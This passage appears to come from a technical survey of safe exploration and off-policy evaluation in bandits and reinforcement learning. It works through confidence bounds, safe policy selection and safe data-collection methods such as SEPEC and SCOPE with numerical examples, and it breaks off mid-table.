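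Late damage reports are a bigger problem for methods that react to harm than for methods that rule it out in advance. Suppose a learner drops an action after its first reported damage. If the action causes damage 10% of the time and reports take 50 rounds to arrive, it can cause about five more incidents before the first report arrives. Hu and colleagues call such unseen losses a "hidden debt". Prudent-Banker allows for this debt, but its guarantee covers the expected total loss, not the loss in each round.

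*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers a hospital that can either test a patient or predict from symptoms whether the patient is sick. A test costs money but reveals whether the patient is sick. If the hospital predicts instead, it never learns whether it was right. It aims to use as few tests as possible while keeping the share of wrong classifications so far at or below α after every patient, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run.

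The model scores each patient by a weighted sum of symptoms and sets the probability of illness to 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A patient with a score near zero is about as likely to be sick as healthy. If the hospital knew the weights and the mix of patients, it would test everyone whose score was within some distance τ of zero and predict whether the rest were ill. The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates both and widens the testing zone to allow for its errors. With high probability, it tests every patient whom a fully informed hospital would test, and the expected number of extra tests is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

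With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one of the safety margins alone exceeds α for about the first 970 patients, so the version in the theorem tests essentially all of them. In simulations with two and eight features, a simplified version never exceeded the permitted error rate, but the fully informed rule often did because it meets the limit only on average.

The limit applies to the cumulative error rate across all patients, so tested patients, who face no risk of error, offset the errors made on untested ones. In the paper's model, scores lie between −1 and 1, so even the clearest prediction is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. To keep the overall error rate at 10%, the hospital can leave at most 37% of patients untested, and each of them faces an error risk of at least 27%. Extending the method to a wider range of scores, where predictions could be more reliable, is future work.

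The proof also assumes that patients are independent draws from one smooth distribution and that the logistic formula is correct. The formula is hard to check because SCOUT gets no outcome data for its confident predictions. If a new strain of the disease caused no fever, the model might confidently classify those patients as healthy, and the true error rate could exceed α undetected. Testing a random 5% of the confident cases and counting each error found there 20 times would give an unbiased estimate of the total number of errors among all confident cases.

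## Can old data show that a new policy is safe to deploy?

Algorithms that learn on a live system have to take some risk to find out which actions are risky. Often, however, an older policy has been running for months, and its records already cover many of the actions a new policy would take. Reweighting these records gives an estimate of the new policy's value, but a single estimate can be much too high by chance. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore computes a lower confidence bound. The new policy's true value is at or above this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is above the baseline's value, there is good evidence for deploying the new policy before anyone has run it.

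### From records to a decision

Suppose a site's current policy shows the lurid headline to 5% of readers and the plain one to the rest. With click rates of 40% and 20%, it earns 0.21 clicks per reader. An editor wants to show everyone the lurid headline. The log has 10,000 records, of which 500 are for the lurid headline, with 200 clicks. The method has three steps:

1. Multiply each outcome by its importance weight, which is 1/0.05 = 20 for the lurid headline and 0 for the plain one.
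2. Average the results, which gives 20 × 200/10,000 = 0.4, and subtract a margin for chance.
3. Deploy the new policy only if the remainder is above 0.21.

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent records, outcomes between 0 and 1 and weights of at most b, it is

b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.024 if the largest weight is 2 and about 0.24 if it is 20. Reducing the second margin to 0.024 would take a hundred times as many records, or one million. The editor's lower bound is 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, so the old policy stays in place.

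Like all reweighting, the method needs overlap. It also needs three other things:

- *Known logging probabilities.* If the site really showed the lurid headline to 10% of readers but recorded the probability as 5%, the log would contain about 400 clicks on it, each with twice the correct weight. The estimate would be 0.8.
- *Bounded outcomes.* A rare outcome far outside the assumed range could change the true average without ever appearing in the log.
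- *Stable conditions.* The new policy must face the same kinds of readers, with the same habits, as the old one did.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh present an algorithm that uses such bounds. The user sets a minimum performance and a value for δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. This probability counts the cases where the algorithm recommends no new policy, so the share of bad policies among those it does recommend can exceed δ. If δ is 0.05 and the algorithm recommends a new policy in only 5% of cases, every one of those policies could be below the minimum.

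### Tighter bounds from the same records

Hoeffding's margin is wider than necessary here. If the editor had tested the lurid headline on 500 readers and got 200 clicks, the same inequality would give a margin of 0.055 and a lower bound of 0.345. The log contains the same 500 readers, but its margin is larger because the formula uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, 0 to 20, and not the fact that nearly all of them are zero.

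The *empirical Bernstein* bound uses the sample variance V as well. Its margin is

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The largest weight now appears only in the second term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the editor's log, V is about 7.84, so the two terms are 0.076 and 0.017. The lower bound rises to 0.31, and the new policy passes.

Even this is not enough when a policy makes many choices in a row, because the weights multiply. If a new policy is at most twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the weight of the whole sequence can reach 2²⁰, or about a million. Thomas and colleagues give an example with 100,000 runs of a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Each run had up to 20 steps, and its result was scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted result was over a billion, but the largest observed was about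 316. The average was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were as follows.

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues' method | 0.154 |

Their method caps every weighted result at a ceiling c before applying the empirical Bernstein bound. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. Lowering c narrows the margin but discards more reward. In the car example, the best ceiling was about 100. The ceiling must not depend on the data used for the bound, so they choose it with one-twentieth of the records and compute the bound from the rest.

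*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact bounds of this kind can still require too much data to be practical in fields such as robotics. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log. It usually needs less data, but its bounds are only approximate.

### Betting against a low value

A newer family of bounds is based on betting. To test whether the new policy's value could be as low as 0.21, imagine a gambler who stakes a fixed share of their money on every record. For each dollar staked, the gambler gets back the weighted outcome divided by 0.21. If the policy's true value is 0.21 or less, a staked dollar returns at most a dollar on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever has 20 times the starting sum is then at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach that sum, the analyst can reject 0.21 with 95%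 confidence. The lower confidence bound is the smallest value that this test does not reject.

Suppose the gambler stakes 1% of their money on each record. A click on the lurid headline returns 20/0.21 = 95 dollars per dollar staked, which multiplies the gambler's money by 1.94. Each of the remaining records loses the 1% stake. One record in 50 is such a click, so the money grows by a factor of 1.94 × 0.99⁴⁹ = 1.19 every 50 records and passes 20 times the starting sum after about 870 records.

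A stake of 1% is close to ideal for these numbers, but the gambler can't know this in advance. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, therefore divide the starting sum among all possible stakes and let each part grow or shrink separately. After n records, the total is at least the wealth the best fixed stake would have produced, divided by √(π(n + 1)). The table shows how many records the editor would need to get the lower bound above 0.21 if clicks arrived at exactly the expected rate.

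| Bound | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 16,600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3,150 |
| Betting, money divided among all stakes | at most 2,160 |
| Betting, best stake known in advance | 870 |

The betting bound needs no upper limit on the weights, since the gambler can never lose more than the stake. Ryu and colleagues also prove a *second-order* guarantee for choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, meaning one that depends on the spread of the weighted outcomes and not just on their range. Earlier guarantees of this type loosened with the root mean square of the weighted outcomes, while this one loosens with their standard deviation. The difference matters most for policies that nearly always do well. If an outcome is 1 in 99% of rounds and 0 otherwise, and all weights are 1, the root mean square is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.0995.

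Betting bounds also remain valid if the analyst keeps checking them. Someone who recomputes an ordinary bound after every record, and stops as soon as it exceeds 0.21, will eventually approve a policy whose true value is exactly 0.21. Ville's inequality holds over the gambler's whole history, so an analyst using a betting bound can stop at any time. Ryu and colleagues take this result from Waudby-Smith and colleagues (2022). The result requires only that each weighted outcome have the same mean whatever the earlier records were. The logging policy may therefore change as it learns, as long as the readers' behaviour stays the same.

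### Turning a reward bound into a harm bound

All these lower bounds are conservative when data are missing, because the estimate counts the reward of an unlogged action as zero, the worst possible value. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound therefore holds even without overlap, and their ceiling on large results is cautious for the same reason.

With costs, as in the earlier examples, both errors instead make a policy look safer than it is. Weighting 1 − cost instead of cost fixes this. If L is a lower bound on this average, the mean cost is at most 1 − L, and any action missing from the log is treated as always doing the maximum harm. A policy that takes only unlogged actions then has an estimated cost of 1 instead of 0, so the bound is uninformative but doesn't understate the harm.

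### One outcome instead of the average

A bound on the average outcome may be enough for a hospital, but it doesn't tell a patient what range to expect for their own outcome. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, compute an interval for the next outcome under the new policy. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of data sets produce intervals that contain the next outcome at least 90% of the time.

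The method first discards records so that the rest look as if the new policy had produced them. It keeps each record with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, B. On average it keeps one record in B, so 10,000 records with weights of up to 20 leave about 500. In the editor's log, these are the 500 records of the lurid headline. The method uses some of the remaining records to fit a model of the likely range of outcomes in each context. It then widens all the ranges by the same amount until few enough of the other remaining records fall outside them.

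With 100 records for this last step, "few enough" means at most 4 misses. If the true miss rate were 10%, 100 records would contain 4 or fewer misses only 2.4% of the time, but 5 or fewer 5.8% of the time, which is above δ. With fewer than 29 records, even zero misses is too little evidence, so the interval becomes infinitely wide.

The 90% coverage is an average over contexts, so the intervals could be right for almost all robust patients and wrong for many frail ones. Wan and colleagues point out that no method can give useful intervals with a guarantee for each context unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. A prediction interval can also leave out rare harm, since "no stroke" is a valid 90% prediction even if a treatment causes a stroke in 4% of patients.

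### Why the best-looking policy needs a wider margin

A bound for one policy fixed in advance does not cover a policy chosen because it scored highest among many. Suppose an analyst compares 100 candidates, all with a true value of 0.20, and that the estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.01. The highest estimate is on average about 0.225, which is 2.5 standard errors too high. An ordinary 95% lower bound subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which leaves 0.209. The lower bound for the top scorer is above its true value in 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% of data sets.

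One remedy is to choose a policy using one part of the data and test it on the rest. Another is to correct for multiple tests, usually with the union bound (here called the Bonferroni correction). The margins in the example are as follows.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bound, not valid for the winner | 0.016 |
| Half the data to choose, half to test | 0.023 |
| Correction for 100 candidates | 0.033 |
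| Correction for 2,949 candidates | 0.041 |

Data splitting has the smaller margin, but the analyst chooses with only half the data and may pick a policy that then fails the test. The correction uses all the data to both choose and test, but its margin must also cover candidates that nobody would have chosen. That margin is also larger than necessary when candidates are similar, because their estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. A correction that accounts for this correlation can be smaller.

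### A noisy short list

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, try to avoid both costs. SNPL, for "safe noisy policy learning", looks for the policy with the best result on one outcome, the goal, while other outcomes, the *guardrails*, must not get worse than the baseline by more than a set proportion. It has three stages:

1. For each candidate, compute lower bounds on how far it stays within the guardrails. Add random noise to the lowest of them and put the candidate on a short list if the result exceeds a threshold that is itself noisy. Stop when the list is full.
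2. Recompute the bounds without noise for the policies on the list, at a slightly stricter error rate.
3. Among the policies that pass every guardrail, return the one with the best estimated goal. If none passes, return the baseline.

The noise makes the list *stable*, a property borrowed from research on data privacy. Changing any one record changes the probability of any given list by a factor of at most e^ε. Because the list depends so little on the details of the data, the analyst can test it on the same data with only a slightly lower permitted error rate. Cho and colleagues set ε = γ/√n. For γ = 0.1, their formula lowers the permitted error rate for the second stage from 10% to about 8.1%.

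The gain comes from correcting for a short list of candidates instead of all of them. With 2,949 candidates and two guardrails, one of the paper's rules of thumb gives a list of about ten, which lowers the logarithm in the finite-sample bound from 11.4 to 5.9. The part of the margin that depends on the variance then shrinks by about 28%, and the part that depends on the largest weight by almost half.

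SNPL has two versions. The finite-sample version combines importance weighting with an empirical Bernstein bound and is valid for any number of records. The asymptotic version uses a *doubly robust* estimate, which predicts each outcome with a model and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. It treats the estimates as normally distributed, and its margins are narrower, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples.

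Cho and colleagues tested both versions on data from a trial of text messages at a large technology company. The trial assigned each of two treatments with probability 1/2, so no weight exceeded 2. The aim was to raise user retention without increasing message costs by more than 50%. They chose among 2,949 candidate policies using about 13,000 records. With 12,000 records, the finite-sample version certified a policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the best competing method. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a guardrail.

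The asymptotic bounds are less reliable with little data. One data-splitting method used these bounds, and with 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies it returned broke a guardrail. With 4,000 records, the Bonferroni correction produced larger average gains than SNPL because it could choose from all the candidates.

On synthetic data, SNPL did much worse.

| Share of runs with a certified new policy | 500 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 2,500 candidates |
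|---|---|---|---|
| SNPL | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| Bonferroni correction | 63% | 54% | 54% |
| Data splitting, 25% to choose | 47% | 51% | 51% |

Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to signal strength, which is very weak in the text-message data. The noise may be another reason. Under their formulas, when the logging probabilities are 1/2, the noise on each candidate has a scale of at least 32η/(γ√n), where η is the maximum length of the list. With η = 10, γ = 0.1 and 12,000 records, the scale is about 29, although all outcomes lie between 0 and 1. A candidate whose lower bound is better by 0.1 is then at most 0.2 percentage points more likely to pass the threshold.

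If the experiments followed these formulas, the short list was close to a random sample. That could work well for the text messages, because Cho and colleagues had already used most of the trial's 1.2 million records to build a set of good candidates. But an analyst could then get much the same result by drawing ten candidates at random before looking at the remaining data, without any noise or stability penalty. The noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing its scale to 0.01 would take about 100 billion records.

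### Deploying new policies while learning

A log from one fixed policy never gains information about actions that the policy avoids. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, combine off-policy evaluation with online learning to get around this. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm, or SEA, starts with a baseline policy and trains a second policy on the baseline's records. After every round it compares the two, and it deploys the new policy once

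lower bound for the new policy ≥ upper bound for the deployed policy.

From then on the new policy collects the data, including on actions the baseline rarely took, and the cycle starts again. The conservative bandits discussed earlier check each exploratory action against a budget, whereas SEA makes one decision about a whole policy. This takes little computation and works with neural networks.

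The theorem guarantees that at any given time SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% for the δ of 0.05 used in the experiments. The guarantee doesn't cover a whole run, in which SEA may check a million times whether to deploy a new policy. A simple fix would be to check only after 1,000 rounds, 2,000 rounds, 4,000 rounds and so on. A run of a million rounds would then have ten checks, and dividing δ by ten to cover all of them widens a Hoeffding margin by only about a third.

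A more serious gap in the proof is that SEA trains and checks the new policy on the same records, while the bound from Thomas and colleagues assumes a policy chosen independently of the data. Training searches through a very large number of policies, which makes the problem of selecting the best-looking candidate worse. Using separate records for training and checking would solve this.

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on classification and document-ranking tasks with simulated feedback, and it never performed worse than the baseline. Neither did a version that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds, and that version often improved faster. After 10,000 rounds of one classification task, its total reward was about 2,090 above the baseline's, compared with 1,720 for SEA. The experiments therefore don't show that the bounds prevented bad deployments.

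When clicks were nearly random, SEA kept the baseline throughout on all three ranking data sets. This was the right choice on one of them, where an ordinary online learner fell below the baseline. On the other two, the online learners improved safely, so SEA's caution made it miss those gains.

### Actions that are not in the log

Music services add new songs every day, and the old policy's log contains no data about them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) presents Safe OPG ("off-policy policy gradient"), a method meant to recommend such items without losing much reward. It trains a policy on one half of the log and uses the other half to compute the lower bound of Thomas and colleagues. If the bound is below a threshold C, the method moves the policy back towards logged actions that did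 well. In the experiments, C is 95% of the old policy's estimated value.

Without overlap, this guarantee can only mean that the policy would be good enough even if every new item earned nothing. Suppose it recommends new items with probability p and earns g times the old policy's reward the rest of the time. The lower bound can then certify it only if

(1 − p) × g ≥ 0.95.

If the policy is no better than the old one on familiar items, p can be at most 5%, and more logged data won't raise this limit. If it is 10% better on familiar items, p can be up to 13.6%. The log can show how much reward the policy can lose on new items and still be safe, but it has no data on how those items perform.

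The same reasoning applies to harm. However long the log is, the analyst knows no more about the actions it doesn't cover than a stage-wise learner knows before its first trial. The policy can therefore take those actions only as often as that learner may choose an unknown action, which was one round in nine in the earlier example. The guarantee also depends on zero being the worst possible reward. If the reward records only whether a user listened to a song, it doesn't measure the damage done when a song makes the user cancel the service.

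In a simulation with ratings of 1,000 films, 200 of them missing from the log, Safe OPG never violated its limit, but it hardly ever recommended a new film. Two standard methods recommended new films much more often but frequently violated the limit. The theory does not strictly guarantee Safe OPG's safety record. Kiyohara and colleagues note that the bound requires the policy and the checking data to be independent, but the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy according to its score on that data.

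They also propose DEPSUE, which updates the policy a few times and lets later versions use the surplus from earlier ones, much as Conservative UCB does. Its limit applies to the average over all deployments, so a later policy may fall below C. They compared DEPSUE with a simple rule that follows the old policy 95% of the time and picks a random new item the other 5%. The test used a document-labelling task with 10,000 labels, 2,000 of which were new. Each cell gives the policy's value relative to the old policy and the share of new items.

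| | Poor old policy | Medium old policy | Near-optimal old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 5% rule | 0.99; 5.0% | 0.98; 5.0% | 0.98; 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 1.09; 9.1% | 1.10; 3.2% | 1.04; 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 1.03; 10.8% | 1.01; 6.7% | 0.97; 2.4% |

The two standard methods violated the limit in all 30 runs for every old policy. With five deployments and a near-optimal old policy, DEPSUE violated it in 2 of 30 runs. It had no violations in the other cases.

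The simple rule of following the old policy 95% of the time never violated the safety constraint, and it needs no logged data. As long as rewards cannot be negative, it earns at least 95% of the old policy's value. Where the old policy was near-optimal, the simple rule also tried more new items than DEPSUE. But DEPSUE earns more on familiar items, so with a poor old policy it could try about twice as many new items as the simple rule and still earn more than the old policy.

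## Can the data for an evaluation be collected safely?

When a log lacks the records an evaluation needs, a company can collect new ones. It then has to choose a logging policy, and the policy that gives the most accurate estimate may do a lot of harm while it runs.

Suppose the editor wants to evaluate "always lurid" by reweighting, with the same click rates as before (40% for the lurid headline and 20% for the plain one). If the logging policy shows the lurid headline with probability p, each weighted record has a variance of 0.4/p − 0.16. This is 7.84 for p = 0.05, 0.64 for p = 0.5 and 0.24 for p = 1. The variance is therefore lowest when every reader sees the lurid headline, but that drives away 40% of them.

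Running the target policy itself, known as *on-policy evaluation*, is not always the most accurate choice either. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that for rewards of 0 or 1 the best logging policy takes each action in proportion to

target policy's probability × √(mean reward).

To evaluate the coin flip between headlines, the site should therefore show the lurid one to 59% of readers instead of 50%. This lowers the variance per record from 0.210 to 0.201 and raises clicks per reader during the test from 0.3 to 0.317. Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy earns more reward than the target policy in general. But they set no separate limit on harm, and here the mean cost rises from the threshold of 0.2 to 0.234.

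The choice of logging policy can matter far more than this. In one of their simulations, the target policy recommends each of the best ten of 10,000 items equally often. If the logging policy picks items uniformly, 1,000 records contain on average one recommendation of those ten items, and it gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimate is usually exactly 0 or 1. Logging with a policy that recommended only the ten items with the highest predicted rewards gave estimates as accurate with 1,000 records as uniform logging did with 100,000. But the predictions were noisy, so such a policy can miss some of the target's items, and reweighting then counts their reward as zero.

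### Guaranteeing a share of the baseline

A common precaution is to let the existing policy handle, say, 95% of the traffic and to choose at random for the rest. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, show that this is safe but often wasteful. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, build on their work with a method called SEPEC. Both papers require the logging policy πₑ to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the baseline's expected reward. With no earlier data, this must hold for every possible set of mean rewards between 0 and 1, which is the same as requiring

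πₑ(a) ≥ (1 − ε) π₀(a) for every action a,

where π₀ is the baseline.

The rule is sufficient because rewards are never negative, so each action contributes at least 1 − ε of what it contributes under the baseline. The rule is also necessary. If the logging policy gives one action less than its minimum share, the policy's expected reward is too low when that action has a mean reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The minimum shares add up to 1 − ε, which leaves a probability of ε to distribute freely.

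Zhu and Kveton want a log that can be used to evaluate any policy, so they use the free probability to make the rarest action as common as possible. For a baseline of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and ε = 0.2, the minimum shares are (0.08, 0.24, 0.48). Raising the first action to 0.24 uses 0.16 of the free probability, and splitting the remaining 0.04 between the first two actions gives (0.26, 0.26, 0.48). They call this procedure *water-filling*. Following the baseline 80% of the time and choosing uniformly otherwise would give the rarest action a probability of only 0.147, and the best safe mixture of the baseline with uniform choice would give it 0.205.

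SEPEC instead designs the log for one comparison, between a target policy π₁ and the baseline. Let d(a) = π₁(a) − π₀(a). The estimated difference in value is the average of each reward times d(a)/πₑ(a), and its variance over T records is

(1/T) × [Σ d(a)²(σₐ² + rₐ²)/πₑ(a) − (V(π₁) − V(π₀))²],

where rₐ and σₐ² are the mean and variance of action a's reward and V is a policy's value. The last term does not depend on the logging policy. Since the company does not know the means and variances in advance, Wan and colleagues replace them with upper bounds that are the same for every action. It then remains to minimize

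Σ d(a)²/πₑ(a)

subject to the minimum shares. Without those, the best choice would be to take each action in proportion to the size of d(a).

In the paper's example, the baseline policy chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and the target policy uses (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). With ε = 0.2, the minimum shares are (0.32, 0.08, 0.40), which leaves a probability of 0.2 to allocate freely. All of it goes to the second action, because that action has by far the smallest minimum share and matters as much to the comparison as the first.

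| Logging policy | Probabilities | Variance objective | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) | 1.13 | Yes |
| Target | (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) | 1.13 | No |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | (0.34, 0.16, 0.50) | 0.83 | Yes |
| A/B test, half of each | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.72 | No |
| SEPEC | (0.32, 0.28, 0.40) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Uniform | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.54 | No |
| Best without a safety limit | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.36 | No |

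The usual safe mixture needs about 37% more records than SEPEC to bring this measure of variance to the same level. SEPEC needs about 67% more than the best unrestricted policy. Most of that increase comes from the third action. Both policies take it equally often, so it has no effect on the difference between them, but 40% of the records must still be of this action in case it is the only one that yields any reward.

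The new log also helps with the confidence bounds of the previous section. If the analyst evaluates the target from the baseline's records, the largest importance weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4. With SEPEC's records it is 0.4/0.28 ≈ 1.43, so the analyst needs about an eighth as many records to get the same margin from Hoeffding's bound.

Zhu and Kveton's water-filling rule gives the same probabilities in this example, but the two methods differ when a rare action is irrelevant to the comparison. For a baseline of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and a target of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), water-filling raises the first two actions to 0.18 each, although only the second matters. SEPEC raises the second to 0.28 and lowers the first to 0.08. Its variance objective is 0.46, compared with 0.64 for water-filling. When a company wants to evaluate several known candidates from one log, Douglas and colleagues recommend replacing the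 single target's probabilities with a "pseudo-target" based on the average of the candidates' squared probabilities.

Wan and colleagues prove that their policy has the lowest worst-case variance of all safe policies. No logging policy is best for every set of rewards. They state that the best unrestricted policy for estimating only the target's value is proportional to π₁(a)(rₐ² + σₐ²). This seems to be a mistake, because minimizing their own variance formula gives π₁(a)√(rₐ² + σₐ²), which agrees with the rule of Douglas and colleagues.

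The minimum shares protect reward and are much weaker as a limit on harm. If reward is 1 minus cost, ε = 0.2 permits a mean cost of up to 0.2 + 0.8 times the baseline's. Suppose the second action in the table always does the maximum harm and the other two do none. The baseline's mean cost is 0.10 and SEPEC's is 0.28, which is exactly the amount permitted. Keeping the cost within 1 + ε times the baseline's, whatever the costs of the actions, would require a maximum share for each action instead:

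πₑ(a) ≤ (1 + ε) π₀(a).

The second action's probability could then rise only to 0.12, and the best variance objective would be 0.94. An action the baseline never takes could not appear in the log.

### How earlier records relax the limit

Guarding against every possible set of rewards is very cautious when the company already has some data. SEPEC can use earlier records to build a confidence region for the mean rewards and then require safety only within that region. Suppose the records show that all three actions in the table have mean rewards between 0.4 and 0.6. The unrestricted policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) then does worst against the baseline when the first two actions have a mean reward of 0.4 and the third has 0.6. In that case the policy earns 0.4 and the baseline earns 0.5, so it just meets the 80% limit. Using the unrestricted policy lowers the variance objective from 0.60 to 0.36, but the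 safety guarantee now holds only with probability 1 − δ.

A confidence region contains infinitely many sets of rewards, so an algorithm can't check them one by one. It starts with a few, finds the best logging policy for those, and looks for the set of rewards in the region under which that policy violates the limit most. It adds that set to the list and repeats until it finds no violation. Because each set of rewards gives a linear constraint on the logging policy, standard methods can solve each round exactly.

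Earlier data also change who bears the risk. Without them, the minimum shares apply in every context, so a clinic would have to protect frail and robust patients separately. When earlier data are available, Wan and colleagues apply the limit only to the average over contexts, so the logging policy may fall short of it for some patients if it makes up for this with others. A clinic could rule this out by applying the relaxed limit to each group separately, but the evaluation would be somewhat less accurate.

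The main simulation used ten actions, 100 earlier records and 500 new ones. Over 2,000 runs, SEPEC had a lower error than both the usual mixture and Zhu and Kveton's method, and it detected a better target policy more often. Losses from safety violations were negligible. When the risk tolerance was very low, A/B tests and uniform logging were slightly more accurate than SEPEC, but they often broke the safety limit. Keeping to the limit reduced accuracy least in a linear model, where trying one action also gives information about others.

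### A limit relative to the policy under test

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, limit cost directly and compare it with the target policy's cost instead of the baseline's. In every context, the logging policy must satisfy

expected cost ≤ (1 + ε) × the target policy's expected cost.

Among the policies that meet this limit and give an unbiased estimate, their method, SCOPE, chooses the one with the lowest variance.

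SCOPE provably does at least as well as on-policy evaluation, because the target policy is always one of its candidates. The target policy meets the limit, since ε is not negative, and it gives an unbiased estimate of its own value. The best candidate therefore cannot have a higher variance than the target policy.

The variance may not be lower, though. For the coin flip between headlines, the most accurate logging policy shows the lurid headline to 59% of readers. With ε = 0, the limit allows at most 50%, so SCOPE runs the coin flip. If it were the plain headline that drove readers away, the more accurate policy would also do less harm, and SCOPE could use it. How much SCOPE reduces the variance therefore depends on whether the informative actions are also the harmful ones.

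A relative limit also permits as much harm as the target policy would do. If the target is "always lurid", SCOPE is allowed to drive away 40% of readers during the test, twice the threshold of 0.2. Chen and colleagues mention a fixed threshold as an alternative but point out that sometimes no logging policy can meet it. Even when one can, the variance guarantee may no longer hold. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, the site can show the lurid headline to at most half of its readers, and the variance per record rises from 0.24 to 0.64. A test that needed 1,000 readers on-policy now needs about 2,670.

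The total number of lost subscribers then rises from 400 to about 530, even though each reader faces half the risk on average. Weighted importance sampling would need about 2,000 readers and lose about 400 subscribers, the same as on-policy evaluation. A limit on the average harm per round can therefore lower each reader's average risk without reducing the test's total harm.

SCOPE also handles policies that make several choices in a row, such as those that control a robot's movements. It works backwards from the last step, which is the same problem as the one above. At each earlier step, it accounts for how much an action adds to the variance of the whole estimate, including variance from later steps. In every situation the system can reach, the expected cost from there to the end must be at most 1 + ε times what the target policy would incur, which guarantees the same limit for the whole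 run. The overall variance may not be the lowest possible, because a later step may use up some permitted cost that would have reduced the variance more at an earlier step.

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE with ε = 0 on a simulated grid and five simulated robots, each with 30 target policies. They compared it with ODI, an earlier method that reduces variance without limiting cost. The figures below are relative to on-policy evaluation, which is set to 1.

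| Test | SCOPE: variance | SCOPE: cost per run | SCOPE: total cost for equal accuracy | ODI: total cost for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Hopper | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
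| Walker | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.03 |

Total cost is roughly the variance times the cost per run, because an estimate with lower variance needs fewer runs. ODI had a slightly lower variance than SCOPE in every test, but each of its runs had a 40% to 74% higher cost than a run of the target policy. In three of the seven tests, running the target policy for longer would have had a lower total cost than using ODI.

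The tests were fairly easy for SCOPE. In the grid, rewards and costs were both random, so informative actions were not especially likely to be harmful. For the robots, the cost was the size of the control signal, a rough stand-in for sudden movements. The reported costs are averages over 30 target policies, so they do not show whether SCOPE stayed within the limit for each one.

The safety proof assumes that the costs are known. In practice, SCOPE estimates them from earlier data, which in these tests came from 1,000 runs of 30 different policies. If those runs contain no accidents of a certain kind, the estimated costs will not include them, and the proof does not account for this error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the logging policy may be inaccurate when earlier data are scarce, and they recommend on-policy evaluation as a "safe backup". But this requires running the target policy,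 and the company may be doing the evaluation to find out whether that policy is safe.

### Collecting data on a safety budget

SEPEC fixes its logging policy in advance, whereas *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) lets the policy change as data arrive. It uses the running limit from conservative bandits, with α as the permitted shortfall, but applies it to the actions' safety values (higher is better) instead of their rewards. The algorithm keeps a cautious estimate of its surplus and runs the baseline when that estimate is negative. Otherwise it explores in the early runs, and later it concentrates on actions that the target policy takes often and whose rewards vary a lot.

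Before exploring, SaVeR checks only that the surplus is not negative, whereas Conservative UCB checks that the total will still meet the limit afterwards. The surplus starts at zero, so SaVeR may explore in the first run. With the figures from the landing-page example, if that run scores zero, it takes nine baseline runs to make up the shortfall. Conservative UCB would have required those nine runs before exploring. SaVeR's theorem gives an upper bound on how many runs end with a negative estimated surplus, and the main term of that bound grows in proportion to the amount of data. The estimate is cautious, so a negative value does not always mean a real violation, but the theorem doesn't show that the limit holds after every run.

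Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that safe collection can be inherently inefficient. Their example has three actions:

| Action | Safety value | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
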